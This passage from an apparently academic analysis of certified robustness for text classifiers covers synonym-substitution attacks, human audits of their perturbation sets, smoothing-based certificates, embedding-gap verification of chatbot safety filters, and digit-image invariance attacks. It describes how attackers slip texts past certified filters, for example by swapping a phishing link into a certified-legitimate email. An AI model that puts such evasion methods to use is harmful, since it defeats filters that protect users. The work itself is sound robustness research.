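Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, also blame the conflict between robustness and accuracy on a definition that enforces local invariance, but they replace it with local equivariance: the model's output should vary around x as the true output does. This is closer in spirit to the exact definition.

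Chowdhury and Urner still require a constant answer but adapt the neighbourhood to each input, an approach they develop further in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022). The model must classify x correctly and give the same answer throughout the largest ball around x on which the best possible classifier's answer stays constant. A review that turns negative only after ten words are replaced would get a large ball, while "The acting is superb" would get a ball containing only itself. The perfect classifier now meets the requirement, but computing the ball requires already having the best possible classifier. Chowdhury and Urner concede that, for this reason, their definition is not technically a valid loss function.

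As a substitute, they measure the distance from x to the nearest training example with a different label and set the radius to at most half that distance, so that balls with different labels can't overlap. They prove that this is safe for a classifier that copies the label of its nearest example, if each input has a fixed label and there are enough examples. The number of examples needed grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. For ten dimensions, one factor in their formula is about six billion, and word vectors typically have hundreds of dimensions.

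The substitute looks especially risky for text. Two independently written hundred-word reviews differ in nearly every position, so half the distance between them is almost fifty words. Changing that many words would be enough to replace every word of praise in a positive review with an insult. A positive review can therefore be made negative with far fewer changes than separate it from the nearest existing negative review.

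Even with the ideal ball, the model only has to be constant where the best classifier is constant. It may also stay constant far outside that region, so a classifier that labels every review positive meets the requirement for every positive review.

The same is true of any guarantee that covers only label-preserving changes. Suppose an oracle identified every positive variant of "The acting is superb", and S(x) contained exactly those variants. The always-positive classifier would be certified on this review and still label "The acting is dreadful" positive. Certificates over all of L(a) and L(b) would rule this out, because the two sets together cover every text that has a label, but they require the task to be solved already. A certificate over a smaller neighbourhood rules it out only if that neighbourhood belongs to a negative review, such as "The acting is terrible", and contains "The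 acting is dreadful". If the test set has no such review, the guarantee needs a separate requirement that the answer change.

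## Do the perturbation sets in use keep the label, the meaning or neither?

A program usually compiles the word lists used in a text guarantee, and nobody checks every entry. To find out whether the resulting S(x) stays inside L(x) or M(x), we need to know how the program picks words and how people judge the results.

### How one program builds its lists

The lists of Jia and colleagues deserve a close look because other researchers have reused them to train and attack robust models. Building the list for one word of one text takes four steps:

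1. Find the word's eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors. Ordinary word vectors put "good" close to "bad" because the two occur in similar sentences. Jia and colleagues therefore use "counter-fitted" vectors, which an extra round of adjustment has changed so that known synonyms lie closer together and known antonyms further apart.
2. Drop any neighbour beyond a fixed distance.
3. Put each remaining neighbour into the text and score the passage around it, six words on either side, with a language model. Drop the neighbour if the log-probability falls by more than 5, which makes the passage about 150 times less likely.
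4. Do all of this on the original text, and allow only one swap per position.

Only the first two steps directly concern meaning, and they use closeness between vectors as a proxy for it. No step uses the label. Jia and colleagues apply the same procedure to IMDB reviews and to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. L(x) changes with the task, so a procedure that doesn't take the task into account can't be designed to preserve it. Such a procedure can be relied on to keep the label only as far as it keeps the meaning.

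Certified accuracy is 72.7% on SNLI, close to the 74.2% on IMDB. Robust training lowered ordinary accuracy on SNLI from 83% to 79%, a smaller drop than on IMDB.

Step 4 makes S(x) easy to describe, since it contains every combination of permitted words. In the earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, each swap changed which swaps were allowed next, so the set had no simple definition. The drawback of the simpler definition is that the language model scores each swap in an otherwise unchanged text and never scores a combination. With eight neighbours and the original word at each position, about 33 replaceable words are enough to produce 10^31 variants, the median for an IMDB review. A variant can have all 33 words replaced, even though each replacement passed the filter only on its own.

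Jia and colleagues print some of the harmful rewordings their search found in these sets. In a scathing review of a Christmas film, the "worst" writing of the year became the "toughest", and a list of really "bad" Christmas films became a list of really "wicked" ones. In a rave about a Jim Carrey film, "beautiful" became "handsome", "incredible" became "unthinkable" and "till" became "unless". Both texts changed meaning, but the Carrey review is still plainly positive. The Christmas review probably still reads as negative because of the complaints around the altered words, although "toughest writing" and "wicked" could both pass for praise.

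Jia and colleagues support their claim that the swaps keep the label by citing a study by Alzantot and colleagues, in which human judges found the altered texts similar to the originals and gave them the original labels. But those judges read texts from a somewhat different attack, which could replace the same word several times and used a language model with only one word of context on each side. Their judgments therefore support the general approach more than this particular set of swaps.

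Ye and colleagues draw their random swaps from longer lists, where a bad word does less harm. It can lower accuracy, but it doesn't enlarge the set the guarantee covers.

### What people made of the swaps

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reach the harshest verdict in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran four attacks against BERT on news topics and Yelp business reviews. TextFooler picks replacements from a word's 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database that groups words by sense. BERT-Attack and BAE use a language model to generate about 50 words that fit the context.

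For each attack, Hauser and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 pairs of words and asked how strongly they agreed that replacing the first word with the second generally "preserves the meaning of a sentence". Ten workers rated each pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Another 100 swaps per attack were shown in short text fragments with the changed word highlighted, and five workers rated whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. In a trial run, many workers agreed that "good" and "bad" were interchangeable, apparently because both fit the same sentence, so the researchers added a warning and some test pairs.

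TextFooler did best. Its swaps averaged 3.47 in context, a little below neutral, and 24% scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). BAE's swaps averaged 1.85, and only 3% scored above 5.

The paper's headline figure, that 96% to 99% of the attacks don't preserve meaning, is a calculation from these ratings. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid. If a share q of single swaps is valid and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, then

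share of valid attacks ≈ p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

With q = 0.24, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 6% if it changes two, and less than 0.1% if it changes five. Across the attacks Hauser and colleagues collected, this gives about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. These percentages are calculated, and no worker judged a complete attacked text. The formula also treats swaps as independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is false. They argue that the estimate is still generous, because readers are probably less forgiving of several changes than of one.

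Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, found nearly the opposite with evaluators who read complete texts. Their attack also draws on the 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours, but it requires the same part of speech and searches for the successful rewording most similar to the original. They asked evaluators to classify a random quarter of the attacked texts without seeing the true labels. The evaluators gave 96% of the IMDB reviews and 92% of the SNLI examples their original labels. They also scored each text's similarity to its original as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the scores averaged 0.93 for IMDB and 0.896 for SNLI. The paper doesn't give the number of evaluators.

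The audit closest to the certified sets is in *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021). It changes a word or so in a film review sentence to make a new sentence, which may have a different meaning. It then looks for a case where replacing one more word with a synonym from the lists of Jia and colleagues changes the model's prediction. For 100 successful attacks, three annotators per item judged the sentiment of the sentences before and after the synonym swap, and the researchers took the median answer. The sentiment stayed the same for 85% of the original review sentences and 71% of the new ones.

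The annotators judged sentiment and did not compare meanings, so these figures measure how often a swap keeps the label. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless report them under the heading of semantic similarity and write that 85% of the original examples "maintain the same meaning". On ordinary review sentences, 15 of 100 single-word swaps changed the label, even though the swaps came from a list meant to preserve labels. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be from about 9% to 24%. Some of the changes may also come from annotators rating lukewarm sentences inconsistently, since the study has no control in which people rate the same sentence twice.

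*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* classifies substitutions using WordNet instead of human raters. Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in news texts, only 20.2% received a synonym in the right sense, while 75.4% received a synonym of a different sense. For example, "recommend" can mean "praise" or "urge", so substitution that ignores the sense may turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". A word's 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours included, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong one, 1.55 other forms of the same word and no antonyms. WordNet recorded no such relation for the other 27.

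WordNet is a strict test of synonymy, since two words can be interchangeable in a review without sharing an entry. The eight nearest neighbours that Jia and colleagues use are also probably better synonyms than the nearest thirty. Still, the finding fits the ratings from Hauser and colleagues, in which most counter-fitted swaps also failed to preserve meaning.

| Audit | What was judged | Criterion | Result |
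|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | One swap in a text fragment | Meaning kept | 3% to 24% of swaps, depending on the attack |
| Same study, by calculation | Whole attacked text | Every swap keeps the meaning | About 1% to 4% of attacks |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | Whole attacked text | Same label | 96% (IMDB), 92% (SNLI) |
| Same study | Whole attacked text beside the original | Similarity from 0 to 1 | 0.93 (IMDB), 0.896 (SNLI) |
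| Zhang and colleagues | One swap in a short sentence | Same sentiment | 85% (original sentences), 71% (new ones) |
| *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* | Words replaced by PWWS | WordNet synonym in the right sense | 20.2% of swaps |

### Why the figures are so far apart

Part of the explanation must be that some of these studies measured whether the meaning stayed the same and others whether the label did. "I highly urge it" fails as a paraphrase, but anyone sorting reviews would still call it positive. The closest thing to a direct comparison is for single swaps from counter-fitted lists, where 24% kept the meaning in one study and 85% kept the sentiment in another. That comparison is imperfect because the texts were different and TextFooler chooses among 50 neighbours instead of eight.

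But the question can't explain everything, because Maheshwary and colleagues' evaluators answered both kinds of question about the same texts and gave high scores both times. The studies differ more in how much text the raters saw. Maheshwary and colleagues' attack changed an average of 3.1% of the words in an IMDB review, or about seven of 215. Someone who compares the original review with the changed one will find them very similar whatever happened to those seven words. Hauser and colleagues also expect high agreement when workers compare long documents that differ in a few words, because the workers won't look at the details.

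Applying the formula from Hauser and colleagues to those reviews shows the size of the effect. If 24% of single swaps are valid, an attack with seven swaps has a 0.24⁷ chance of being valid, or about 1 in 22,000. Yet evaluators gave the reviews an average similarity of 0.93. Better individual swaps may account for some of this, since the attack maximises similarity, but even if 90% of swaps were valid, only 48% of the reviews would pass. The formula requires every changed word to keep its meaning, while the evaluators' ratings reflect whether the review as a whole says roughly the same thing. Papers that call their perturbations "meaning-preserving" rarely specify which standard they use. M(x) requires the stricter one, because it contains only texts that mean the same.

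An accumulation of swaps also affects a text's label differently from its meaning. One bad swap is enough to change what a text means, but most words in a long review have little influence on the verdict. In SNLI, the altered sentence has about eight words, so there is less text to outweigh a bad swap. In an inference example from Maheshwary and colleagues, the first sentence says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the attack changed "ski" to "skating" in the second. The model's answer changed from "follows" to "neutral", and the paper lists this as a successful attack. But the new answer was correct, because a claim about skating resorts doesn't follow from one about ski resorts.

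The attack and its thresholds matter too. TextFooler is supposed to keep the altered text close to the original by a measure of sentence similarity, but the standard implementation compares each new version with the previous one, so the text can drift at every step. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare with the original instead, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. Stricter word and sentence thresholds lowered it to 8% on news and 11% on Yelp. Jia and colleagues avoid this drift by fixing every list in advance, which is a good reason not to apply the 96% figure to their sets.

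Stricter thresholds, though, can reject acceptable swaps and still admit wrong ones. Morris and colleagues looked for the similarity scores at which raters agreed, on average, that meaning was preserved, and found these to be 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences. Hauser and colleagues object that these values discard many swaps that people accept. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* finds that similarity between counter-fitted vectors separates right-sense synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98 out of 1. For separating right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms, the score is only 0.627, where guessing would give 0.5. A tighter distance limit in step 2 would therefore do little about "urge". Sentence similarity is no better, since replacing words with antonyms lowers it about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

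### Attack outputs and ordinary members

Every human audit described here looked at the output of an attack, which is not a random sample of S(x) because an attack keeps the rewordings that fool a model. On the news texts, the words that TextFooler removed had occurred a median of 736 times in BERT's training data for the task, and the words it inserted a median of 18 times. The removed word was relatively most frequent in texts of the correct class in 67% of cases. For inserted words this was 25%, as expected from picking among the four topics at random. Inserted words like these are more likely than most to sound odd or to suggest another label. Zhang and colleagues also select, taking for each sentence the pair of synonyms for which the model's scores differ most, so ordinary single swaps from the same list probably keep the sentiment more than 85% of the time.

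Successful attacks are also unrepresentative of certified sets, whose typical member contains far more changes. Suppose a review has 33 replaceable words, each with eight substitutes. A random member keeps only about one in nine of the original words, so it has about 29 new ones. If each swap independently had a 99% chance of keeping the meaning, 75% of such members would keep it through every swap. At 95% per swap the share would be 23%, and at 90% it would be 5%. So even with a much better word list than any in the audits, most members of a set would fail the strict test of meaning.

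The label may well survive in most of those members. A random draw will weaken some words of praise and strengthen others, while an attack can push them all in one direction. A set could preserve the label in almost every member and the meaning in almost none, and an attacker could still find a member that preserves neither. We can't tell from the existing audits how common this is, because nobody in them labelled random members of S(x).

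### What a sample can prove

Suppose that somebody did. They draw 300 random variants of one review, a panel labels them, and all 300 keep the original label. If a share p of the whole set breaks the label, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^300. This drops below 5% once p exceeds

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994.

So we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the set breaks the label. In a set with 10^31 members, that could still be 10^29 members. This matters because a certificate covers every member of the set, and an attacker needs only one.

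The bound shrinks only roughly as 3/n for n clean draws, so pushing it below a single violator would take about 3 × 10^31 labels, three times the number of variants. Sampling from many reviews instead of one would give a useful estimate of the average share of violators across the test set, but it would leave the same gap for each review.

Checking the lists of substitutes is more promising than checking the full texts. The review with 33 replaceable words has only 33 × 8 = 264 single swaps, which a few people could judge in an afternoon. Suppose each substitute means exactly the same as the original word in its place, and the meaning of the review depends only on the meanings of its words and their arrangement. Then all 10^31 variants mean the same, and a few hundred judgements would be enough to establish that S(x) lies inside M(x).

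This shortcut doesn't work for labels. Suppose a review praises four things and criticises one, and readers judge it by whether it contains more praise or more criticism. A swap that turns any one compliment into a complaint leaves three compliments and two complaints, so the review is still positive. Two such swaps make it negative. Each swap passes the check on its own, but some combinations fail. For an aim like "same label", a list of approved pairs therefore isn't enough, and someone has to show how the swaps combine.

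Approving the word pairs once for all texts would be affordable, at roughly $41,000, but pairs judged without context are a poor guide. The estimate covers at most about 205,000 pairs, since 25,611 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary of Jia and colleagues have neighbours. It assumes the rates that Hauser and colleagues paid, which were two dollars per worker for a hundred pairs, with ten workers for each pair. PWWS swaps averaged 3.83 when workers saw only the two words and 2.70 when they also saw the surrounding text, because WordNet often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. Workers would therefore have to approve the pairs again for each text, or at least for each sense of each word.

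### Regions without word lists

People can read any variant made from a word list, but some verifiers use variants that can't all be read. They use an embedding, a function that turns a whole sentence into a single list of numbers, and prove that a classifier gives the same answer throughout a region of the resulting space. Casadio and colleagues study this approach with chatbots that must recognise when a user asks whether they are human, and with filters for medical questions.

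Most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any sentence, and there is no general way to find the sentences inside a given region. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They also use the term when the embedding places sentences with different meanings close together.

A proof may therefore cover almost no altered sentences. For more than 98% of the very small cubes around the known sentences, specially trained networks provably gave the same answer throughout the cube. But when the researchers changed letters and words to make new variants, only 1.95% of the variants of the human-or-robot questions fell inside any cube, as did only 10 of the 11,209 variants of the medical questions. Boxes fitted around sets of reworded sentences contained far more, with 47.67% of 144,500 new variants inside them in the human-or-robot data. However, even the best network for this method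 was verified on only 45% of the boxes.

Those coverage figures count program-generated variants, including some with an added negation, and assume that all of them belong to the original class. For this task a negation may be harmless, since "Aren't you a chatbot?" asks about the same thing as "Are you a chatbot?" But some automatic rewordings do change the class. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a user writes that they like to chat to a human and then asks "are you one?" Vicuna, an open language model, rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new sentence no longer asks whether the user is talking to a human, so it keeps neither the meaning nor the label. If its point lies in a verified region for questions about identity, the classifier is still guaranteed to label it as a question about identity.

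Casadio and colleagues call it an embedding error when a sentence from another class falls inside a region verified for this one. This can happen because the rewording program produced sentences outside the class and the region was built around them, or because the embedding placed an unrelated sentence nearby. They recommend measuring these errors and reporting them alongside the share of regions verified and the share of new sentences covered. These measurements would give users information that the proof can't, because the verifier processes only points, not the meanings of sentences.

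How much an embedding error matters depends on which class the region represents. In a region verified for questions about identity, the error makes the chatbot explain that it is a machine to someone who hadn't asked. In a region verified as safe, the error can let through a dangerous request that the proof wrongly covers. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the class that the filter must never miss, and accept some false alarms.

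## How can a correct proof certify a wrong answer?

Suppose that x has a certificate and that S(x) contains a text z whose true label differs from x's. The certificate proves that f(x') = O(x) for every x' in S(x), so f(z) = O(x). But O(z) ≠ O(x), so f(z) ≠ O(z). The certificate for x therefore implies that the classifier mislabels z.

We can know this without running the classifier on z. If the oracle rejects z instead of giving it another label, the classifier assigns a label to a text that has none, which may or may not matter in practice.

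We can also estimate the minimum number of such errors across a test set. Let c be the certified accuracy and q the share of test texts whose S(x) contains a text with another label. If c + q is more than 1, the two groups must overlap, and at least c + q − 1 of the test texts have a certificate that proves an error. With c = 60% and q = 70%, that is at least 30%. A classifier that never makes a mistake can't have a certified accuracy above 1 − q, so a classifier that exceeds this limit must be wrong somewhere.

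### Certificates that count words

With word lists, q depends on how many bad entries the lists contain. Some certificates use no lists and limit only the number of edits, so they also cover replacements that reverse the meaning. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, avoid lists because a guarantee over a word list assumes that the defender knows which synonyms an attacker will use, but real attackers can choose from longer lists, generate replacements with a language model or misspell words. Their method, RanMASK, covers every replacement of up to d words by any other words.

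RanMASK is a form of randomised smoothing in which each copy of the text has most of its words hidden at random before a base classifier labels it. Suppose the text has h words, k of them stay visible, and an attacker has replaced d words. The chance that at least one replaced word is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In all other copies the replaced words are hidden, so the copy looks the same as a copy of the original and gets the same label. The share of copies with the correct label can therefore fall by at most Δ, and if it still exceeds one half, the majority can't change.

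The review "The film is always funny, and anyone who loves a good story with a warm heart will enjoy every minute" has 20 words. If RanMASK hides 80% of them, each masked copy shows four. When two words are replaced, the fraction of copies that show at least one replaced word is Δ = 1 − 3,060/4,845, or about 0.37. If the base classifier calls 90% of the masked copies positive, it will still call at least 53% positive after any two replacements, so the review has a certificate for two words.

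Replacing "always" with "never" and "enjoy" with "hate" gives "The film is never funny, and anyone who loves a good story with a warm heart will hate every minute." Only two words differ, so the certificate proves that the classifier labels this review positive.

Two word replacements are often more than enough to reverse a sentence's sentiment. One of the paper's positive examples is "The tenderness of the piece is still intact," and changing "intact" to "missing" makes it negative.

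Zeng and colleagues report certificates that cover the replacement of any two words for more than half of the test sentences in SST2, a collection of short sentences from film reviews. Nobody has measured how many of these sentences can be reversed in meaning by changing two words. If the share were 90%, at least 40% of the test sentences would have a certificate that guarantees a wrong label for either the sentence or its reversed version. For news topics, they report certificates that cover five replaced words, in articles of 43 words on average. They present this as an advance on an image method that covered only 8 of 784 pixels, but they also note that replacing five words can significantly change how a text expresses its meaning.

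On SST2, certificates that cover more words come with lower accuracy. With 30% of the words hidden, the classifier is right about 92.4% of unaltered sentences, but the median certificate covers one word. Raising the median to two words requires hiding 70% or 80% of the words, which lowers accuracy to 83.3% or 81.4%, respectively. At 90%, training fails. Zeng and colleagues explain that sentiment often depends on very few words: if "love" is the only positive word in a sentence, most masked copies no longer contain it once more than half the words are hidden. This dependence also makes it easy to reverse a sentence's sentiment by replacing two words.

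Some of the published certificates may also be weaker than they look. Zeng and colleagues subtract βΔ rather than Δ, where β is the share of copies with the correct label among those that show at least one of the words to be replaced. This is valid if β is known for those words. In practice they set β to the share of correct labels among all copies, which is about right for randomly chosen words but may not be for words an attacker chooses. Suppose that 80% of the copies of the 20-word review are positive. The approximation leaves 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.37, or just over one half, which is enough for a certificate. But if every copy that shows "always" or "enjoy" is positive, β is 1 for these two words, and the guaranteed share is only 43%. The example with 90% avoids this problem because it subtracts all of Δ.

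Zeng and colleagues define adversarial examples in a way that excludes reversals like "never funny". At most d words may differ, and the change must be slight enough, as measured by a second function, to keep the true label. A text also doesn't count as adversarial if human annotators give it a new label or can't decide. But the proof in their appendix uses only the number of changed words, and the algorithm that issues certificates never computes the second function. The certificates therefore cover the excluded texts too, and the classifier keeps its answer on them even when the changed words have made that answer wrong.

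### Deleting "not"

RanMASK doesn't cover deletions. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) covers any mixture of up to r inserted, deleted and replaced words. It also uses smoothing, but makes its copies by deleting each word with a high probability, usually 80% to 95%. With a deletion rate of 90%, two particular words both disappear from 81% of the copies. Replacing them can shift each label's share by at most 19 percentage points, so a certificate for two edits requires a lead of 38 points, and a split of 70% to 30% is enough.

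"The acting is not superb" is a negative review, and deleting "not" makes it positive. If a certificate guarantees that the classifier's negative label will survive even one word edit, the classifier provably labels "The acting is superb" negative too.

The method makes it hard to label both sentences correctly. It removes "not" from 90% of the copies of the first sentence, which makes them indistinguishable from copies of the second. The share of copies labeled positive can therefore differ by at most ten percentage points between the two sentences. For both labels to be correct, that share must be just below 50% for the first sentence and just above 50% for the second, and neither margin is large enough for a certificate.

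On IMDB, the median certificate covers two edits. Accuracy on unaltered reviews is 88.26%, compared with 93.47% for the same kind of model without smoothing, which is the largest drop in accuracy among the five datasets. Huang, Marchant and colleagues suggest that sentiment is more sensitive to small changes, such as adding or removing "not".

Their formal condition requires f(x') = f(x) for every x' within r edits and doesn't involve the true label. They discuss label change in the limitations, conceding that a few edits can change what a text means in some tasks and that sentiment may depend on a single adjective. They don't estimate how often this happens within the certified distance. It is probably much rarer for IMDB than for SST2, because an IMDB review has about 230 words and one misplaced "not" seldom outweighs the rest.

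The paper also compares certificates by how many texts they cover, treating a larger number as better. The median for IMDB is about 3 × 10^14. This count includes every variant that reverses the reviewer's verdict. It accurately measures how much a classifier has been proved to ignore, but using it to measure quality assumes that the classifier should ignore every variation in S(x).

Abad Rocamora and colleagues count edits by character and certify robustness to one or two. Deleting "not" and a space takes four edits, so their guarantee doesn't cover it. But one edit changes "The acting is not superb" to "The acting is now superb", which is positive, and two deletions turn "unfunny" into "funny".

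Their method limits how much any single character can affect the classifier's scores. The margin is the predicted label's score minus a rival's score, and they compute a number G such that one edit can never change the margin by more than G. Dividing the margin by G and rounding down gives the number of edits guaranteed not to change the predicted label. If the margin is 2.3 and G is 1, the guarantee covers two edits.

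Suppose such a classifier correctly labels both "not superb" and "now superb". The single edit between them must then remove the whole margin for "negative" and create the margin for "positive". The sum of the two margins can't exceed G, so at least one of the sentences has no certificate. The paper justifies the edit distance as a way to keep changes imperceptible, but changing "not" to "now" is easy to overlook and still changes the verdict.

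### The digit experiments

Research on images first drew attention to this problem. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen et al., 2019) introduced adversarial examples that change what a person sees but not the model's response. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019) then examined whether training against ordinary attacks makes models more vulnerable to such examples.

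One of the paper's examples is a classifier that turns every grey pixel black or white before classifying an image. Faint noise has little effect on it, because few pixels cross the threshold. But someone can draw a 4 over a 1 in grey strokes that stay below the threshold. A person then sees a 4, while the classifier still processes the same black-and-white 1.

Another example shows why testing for one kind of error isn't enough. A classifier has to tell points on an inner sphere from points on an outer one in 500 dimensions, but it ignores ten of the dimensions. It still labels nearly every test point correctly. An attacker can exploit its excessive sensitivity by moving a point along the outer sphere until the classifier labels it as inner. An attacker can also exploit its excessive invariance by moving a point from the inner sphere to the outer one using only the ignored dimensions, which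 leaves the label unchanged. Each attack fails on the other sphere, so a test that used only one would miss the other kind of error.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues extended the work to a classifier with a certificate. They used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. The classifier had a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

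To change the digit within that limit, their program slightly shifts, rotates and resizes training images of other digits and looks for one close to the original. It then blends the original towards this image as far as the limit allows. They made 100 altered images this way. One of the researchers also altered 50 randomly chosen test images by hand, using an editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered and half drawn at random from the altered images. All evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. At the 0.4 limit, 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-made ones reached the 70% agreement required for a new label.

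The certified classifier gave the original label to 96% of the program's images, as expected from its certificate. But it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%), and on 12% of the hand-made images. A classifier that always gave the original label would score the same, because the alteration failed to change the human label on 63% of the program's images and 12% of the hand-made ones. If the hand-made images are typical, q is 88%, and with c at 87%, at least 75% of the test images have a certificate that guarantees an error. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but it doesn't establish 87% accuracy under attack.

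The 2020 paper gives clearer evidence than the 2019 one that robust training causes the problem. In 2019, on images where a few dozen pixels had changed and people saw a new digit, an undefended network's labels matched people's 54% of the time, and one robust model's matched 58% of the time. On images with small changes to every pixel, the undefended network scored 0%, so no model could do worse. In 2020, the undefended network scored 80% and 33% on the same kinds of image, and every robust model did worse. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against increasingly large changes, and the networks' labels matched people's less often as the limit on the changes rose. This series is better evidence than the comparison between separate models because only the limit changed.

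The counts of successful alterations are also inconsistent. For the attack that changes a few dozen pixels, the 2020 text reports 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without consensus, which adds up to 107 out of 100. The 2019 text gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100, but its table also lists 55%. The larger number may include images for which the most common answer was new but fell short of 70%.

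In a later study, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) used the program that alters the images to produce training data and found that it didn't determine the labels correctly. They had ten people label 500 of the images and used the most common answer for each. When they retrained an ordinary network on images with the program's labels, its accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%, but with human labels it fell only to 95.0%.

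Rauter and colleagues don't say how many labels were wrong. The human study by Tramèr and colleagues suggests that the number could be high, since the program changed the perceived digit in only 37 of 100 images at the 0.4 limit. Anyone who assumed that it always succeeded would mislabel most of the images. The 63% and 12% don't depend on this assumption, because both compare the classifier with human labels. Rauter and colleagues also confirmed the main effect with their own network, which classified 80.0% of the hand-made images correctly before training against ordinary attacks and 57.9% afterwards.

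### Why the test scores stay high

The certified model ignores the difference between a 3 and a 5, yet it doesn't do badly on a test full of them, because the altered images never appear in the test data. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinite supply of such images might not contain the altered ones they made. The classifier can therefore be wrong throughout the space between ordinary 3s and ordinary 5s without lowering its test score.

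But the model still has to recognise ordinary digits, using something that the permitted changes can't alter. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly robust feature, meaning a property that predicts the label in the dataset and is hard to change, but doesn't determine the label for a person. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, though nobody would define an 8 that way. Changing pixels by 0.4 barely affects this number, since most are close to 0 or 1 and can't cross the halfway point.

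They make the idea precise with an artificial task. Toss a fair coin to get z, which is 1 or −1. The input contains a feature x₁ = z/2 and another feature x₂, which equals z with probability

(1 + 1/k) / 2

and −z otherwise. There are also many weak features, which the paper uses to explain excessive sensitivity. The true label is the sign of x₁, whatever x₂ happens to be.

In the real world, k is large. At k = 100, x₂ matches the true label 50.5% of the time and is nearly useless for predicting it. But datasets are cleaned, standardised samples, which Tramèr and colleagues model by lowering k to just above 1. At k = 1.1, x₂ matches the label about 95% of the time.

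Now suppose the answer must stay the same when every feature may move by up to 0.99. A classifier that uses x₁ is right about every input, but x₁ is only 0.5 away from zero, so an attacker can always change its sign, and the classifier's certified accuracy is zero. For a classifier that uses x₂, the answer can't change, because x₂ is 1 or −1 and a move of 0.99 can't reverse its sign. Its certified accuracy is about 95% (the paper also adds a little random error to the labels, which hardly changes the figure). But wherever this classifier is right, moving x₁ past zero changes the true label without changing the classifier's answer. So for every input there is a permitted change after which the classifier is wrong.

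Training for certified accuracy at this distance therefore favors classifiers that ignore the feature that defines the task. The same could happen with text. In the 20-word review, "loves", "good", "story", "warm" and "heart" remain after the verdict is reversed. If such words occur mostly in positive reviews, a classifier can rely on them and score well on both ordinary and certified accuracy. Heavy masking encourages this, because the base classifier must predict the verdict from whichever four words are left unmasked.

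Researchers can reduce the problem for images by certifying smaller changes, although Tramèr and colleagues found some excess invariance even in networks trained to resist modest changes. They also trained networks on shifted and rotated digits, since neither change affects the label. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network. Certifying smaller changes isn't an option for a review when a single word can reverse its meaning.

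### Is it enough to limit the attacker?

One can defend these certificates by giving them a narrower purpose, which is to show that a few edits won't get a bad message through the filter. A spammer wants to get spam through. If six edits turn the message into a harmless note, it no longer works as spam, and a filter that still blocks it has only raised a false alarm. On this view, the certificate doesn't have to be right about every text in S(x).

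Zeng and colleagues' definition fits this view, since a text whose true label has changed doesn't count as an attack. Huang, Marchant and colleagues also consider attackers' motives. They note that few people would have a reason to attack a classifier of news topics or film reviews, so they add datasets of spam and unreliable news. Their median certificate for the spam dataset covers six edits, with 97.81% accuracy on unaltered messages.

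This defence works for messages that are spam before any edits. A certificate that six edits can't get such a message past the filter is useful even if a few of the variants it covers would be harmless.

But the median covers the whole test set, which also contains legitimate messages. An attacker could copy a colleague's email that links to the minutes of a meeting and replace the link with one to a page that steals passwords. Huang, Marchant and colleagues split texts at spaces, so the link is one word and replacing it is one edit. If the original is certified as legitimate, the certificate guarantees that the filter will also classify the copy as legitimate and let it through, so the attacker doesn't need to change the classifier's answer.

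The news collections raise a similar difficulty. Huang, Marchant and colleagues say that detecting fake news, unlike detecting sentiment, usually depends on features spread across the text. That is plausible if the label refers to an article's style or the kind of outlet that published it. If the label refers to whether the report is true, inserting "not" into one sentence can change it, yet their median certificate for one of these collections covers eight edits.

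So the defence holds for one class at a time, and only where changing the true label would defeat the attacker's purpose. It supports certifying spam as spam, much as Casadio and colleagues verify only the class that their filter must never miss. It doesn't support counting certificates for legitimate messages in the same score. Film reviews have no class to protect in this way, because mistaking a complaint for praise is as much an error as the reverse.

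## Do text models made robust to synonyms ignore changes that matter?

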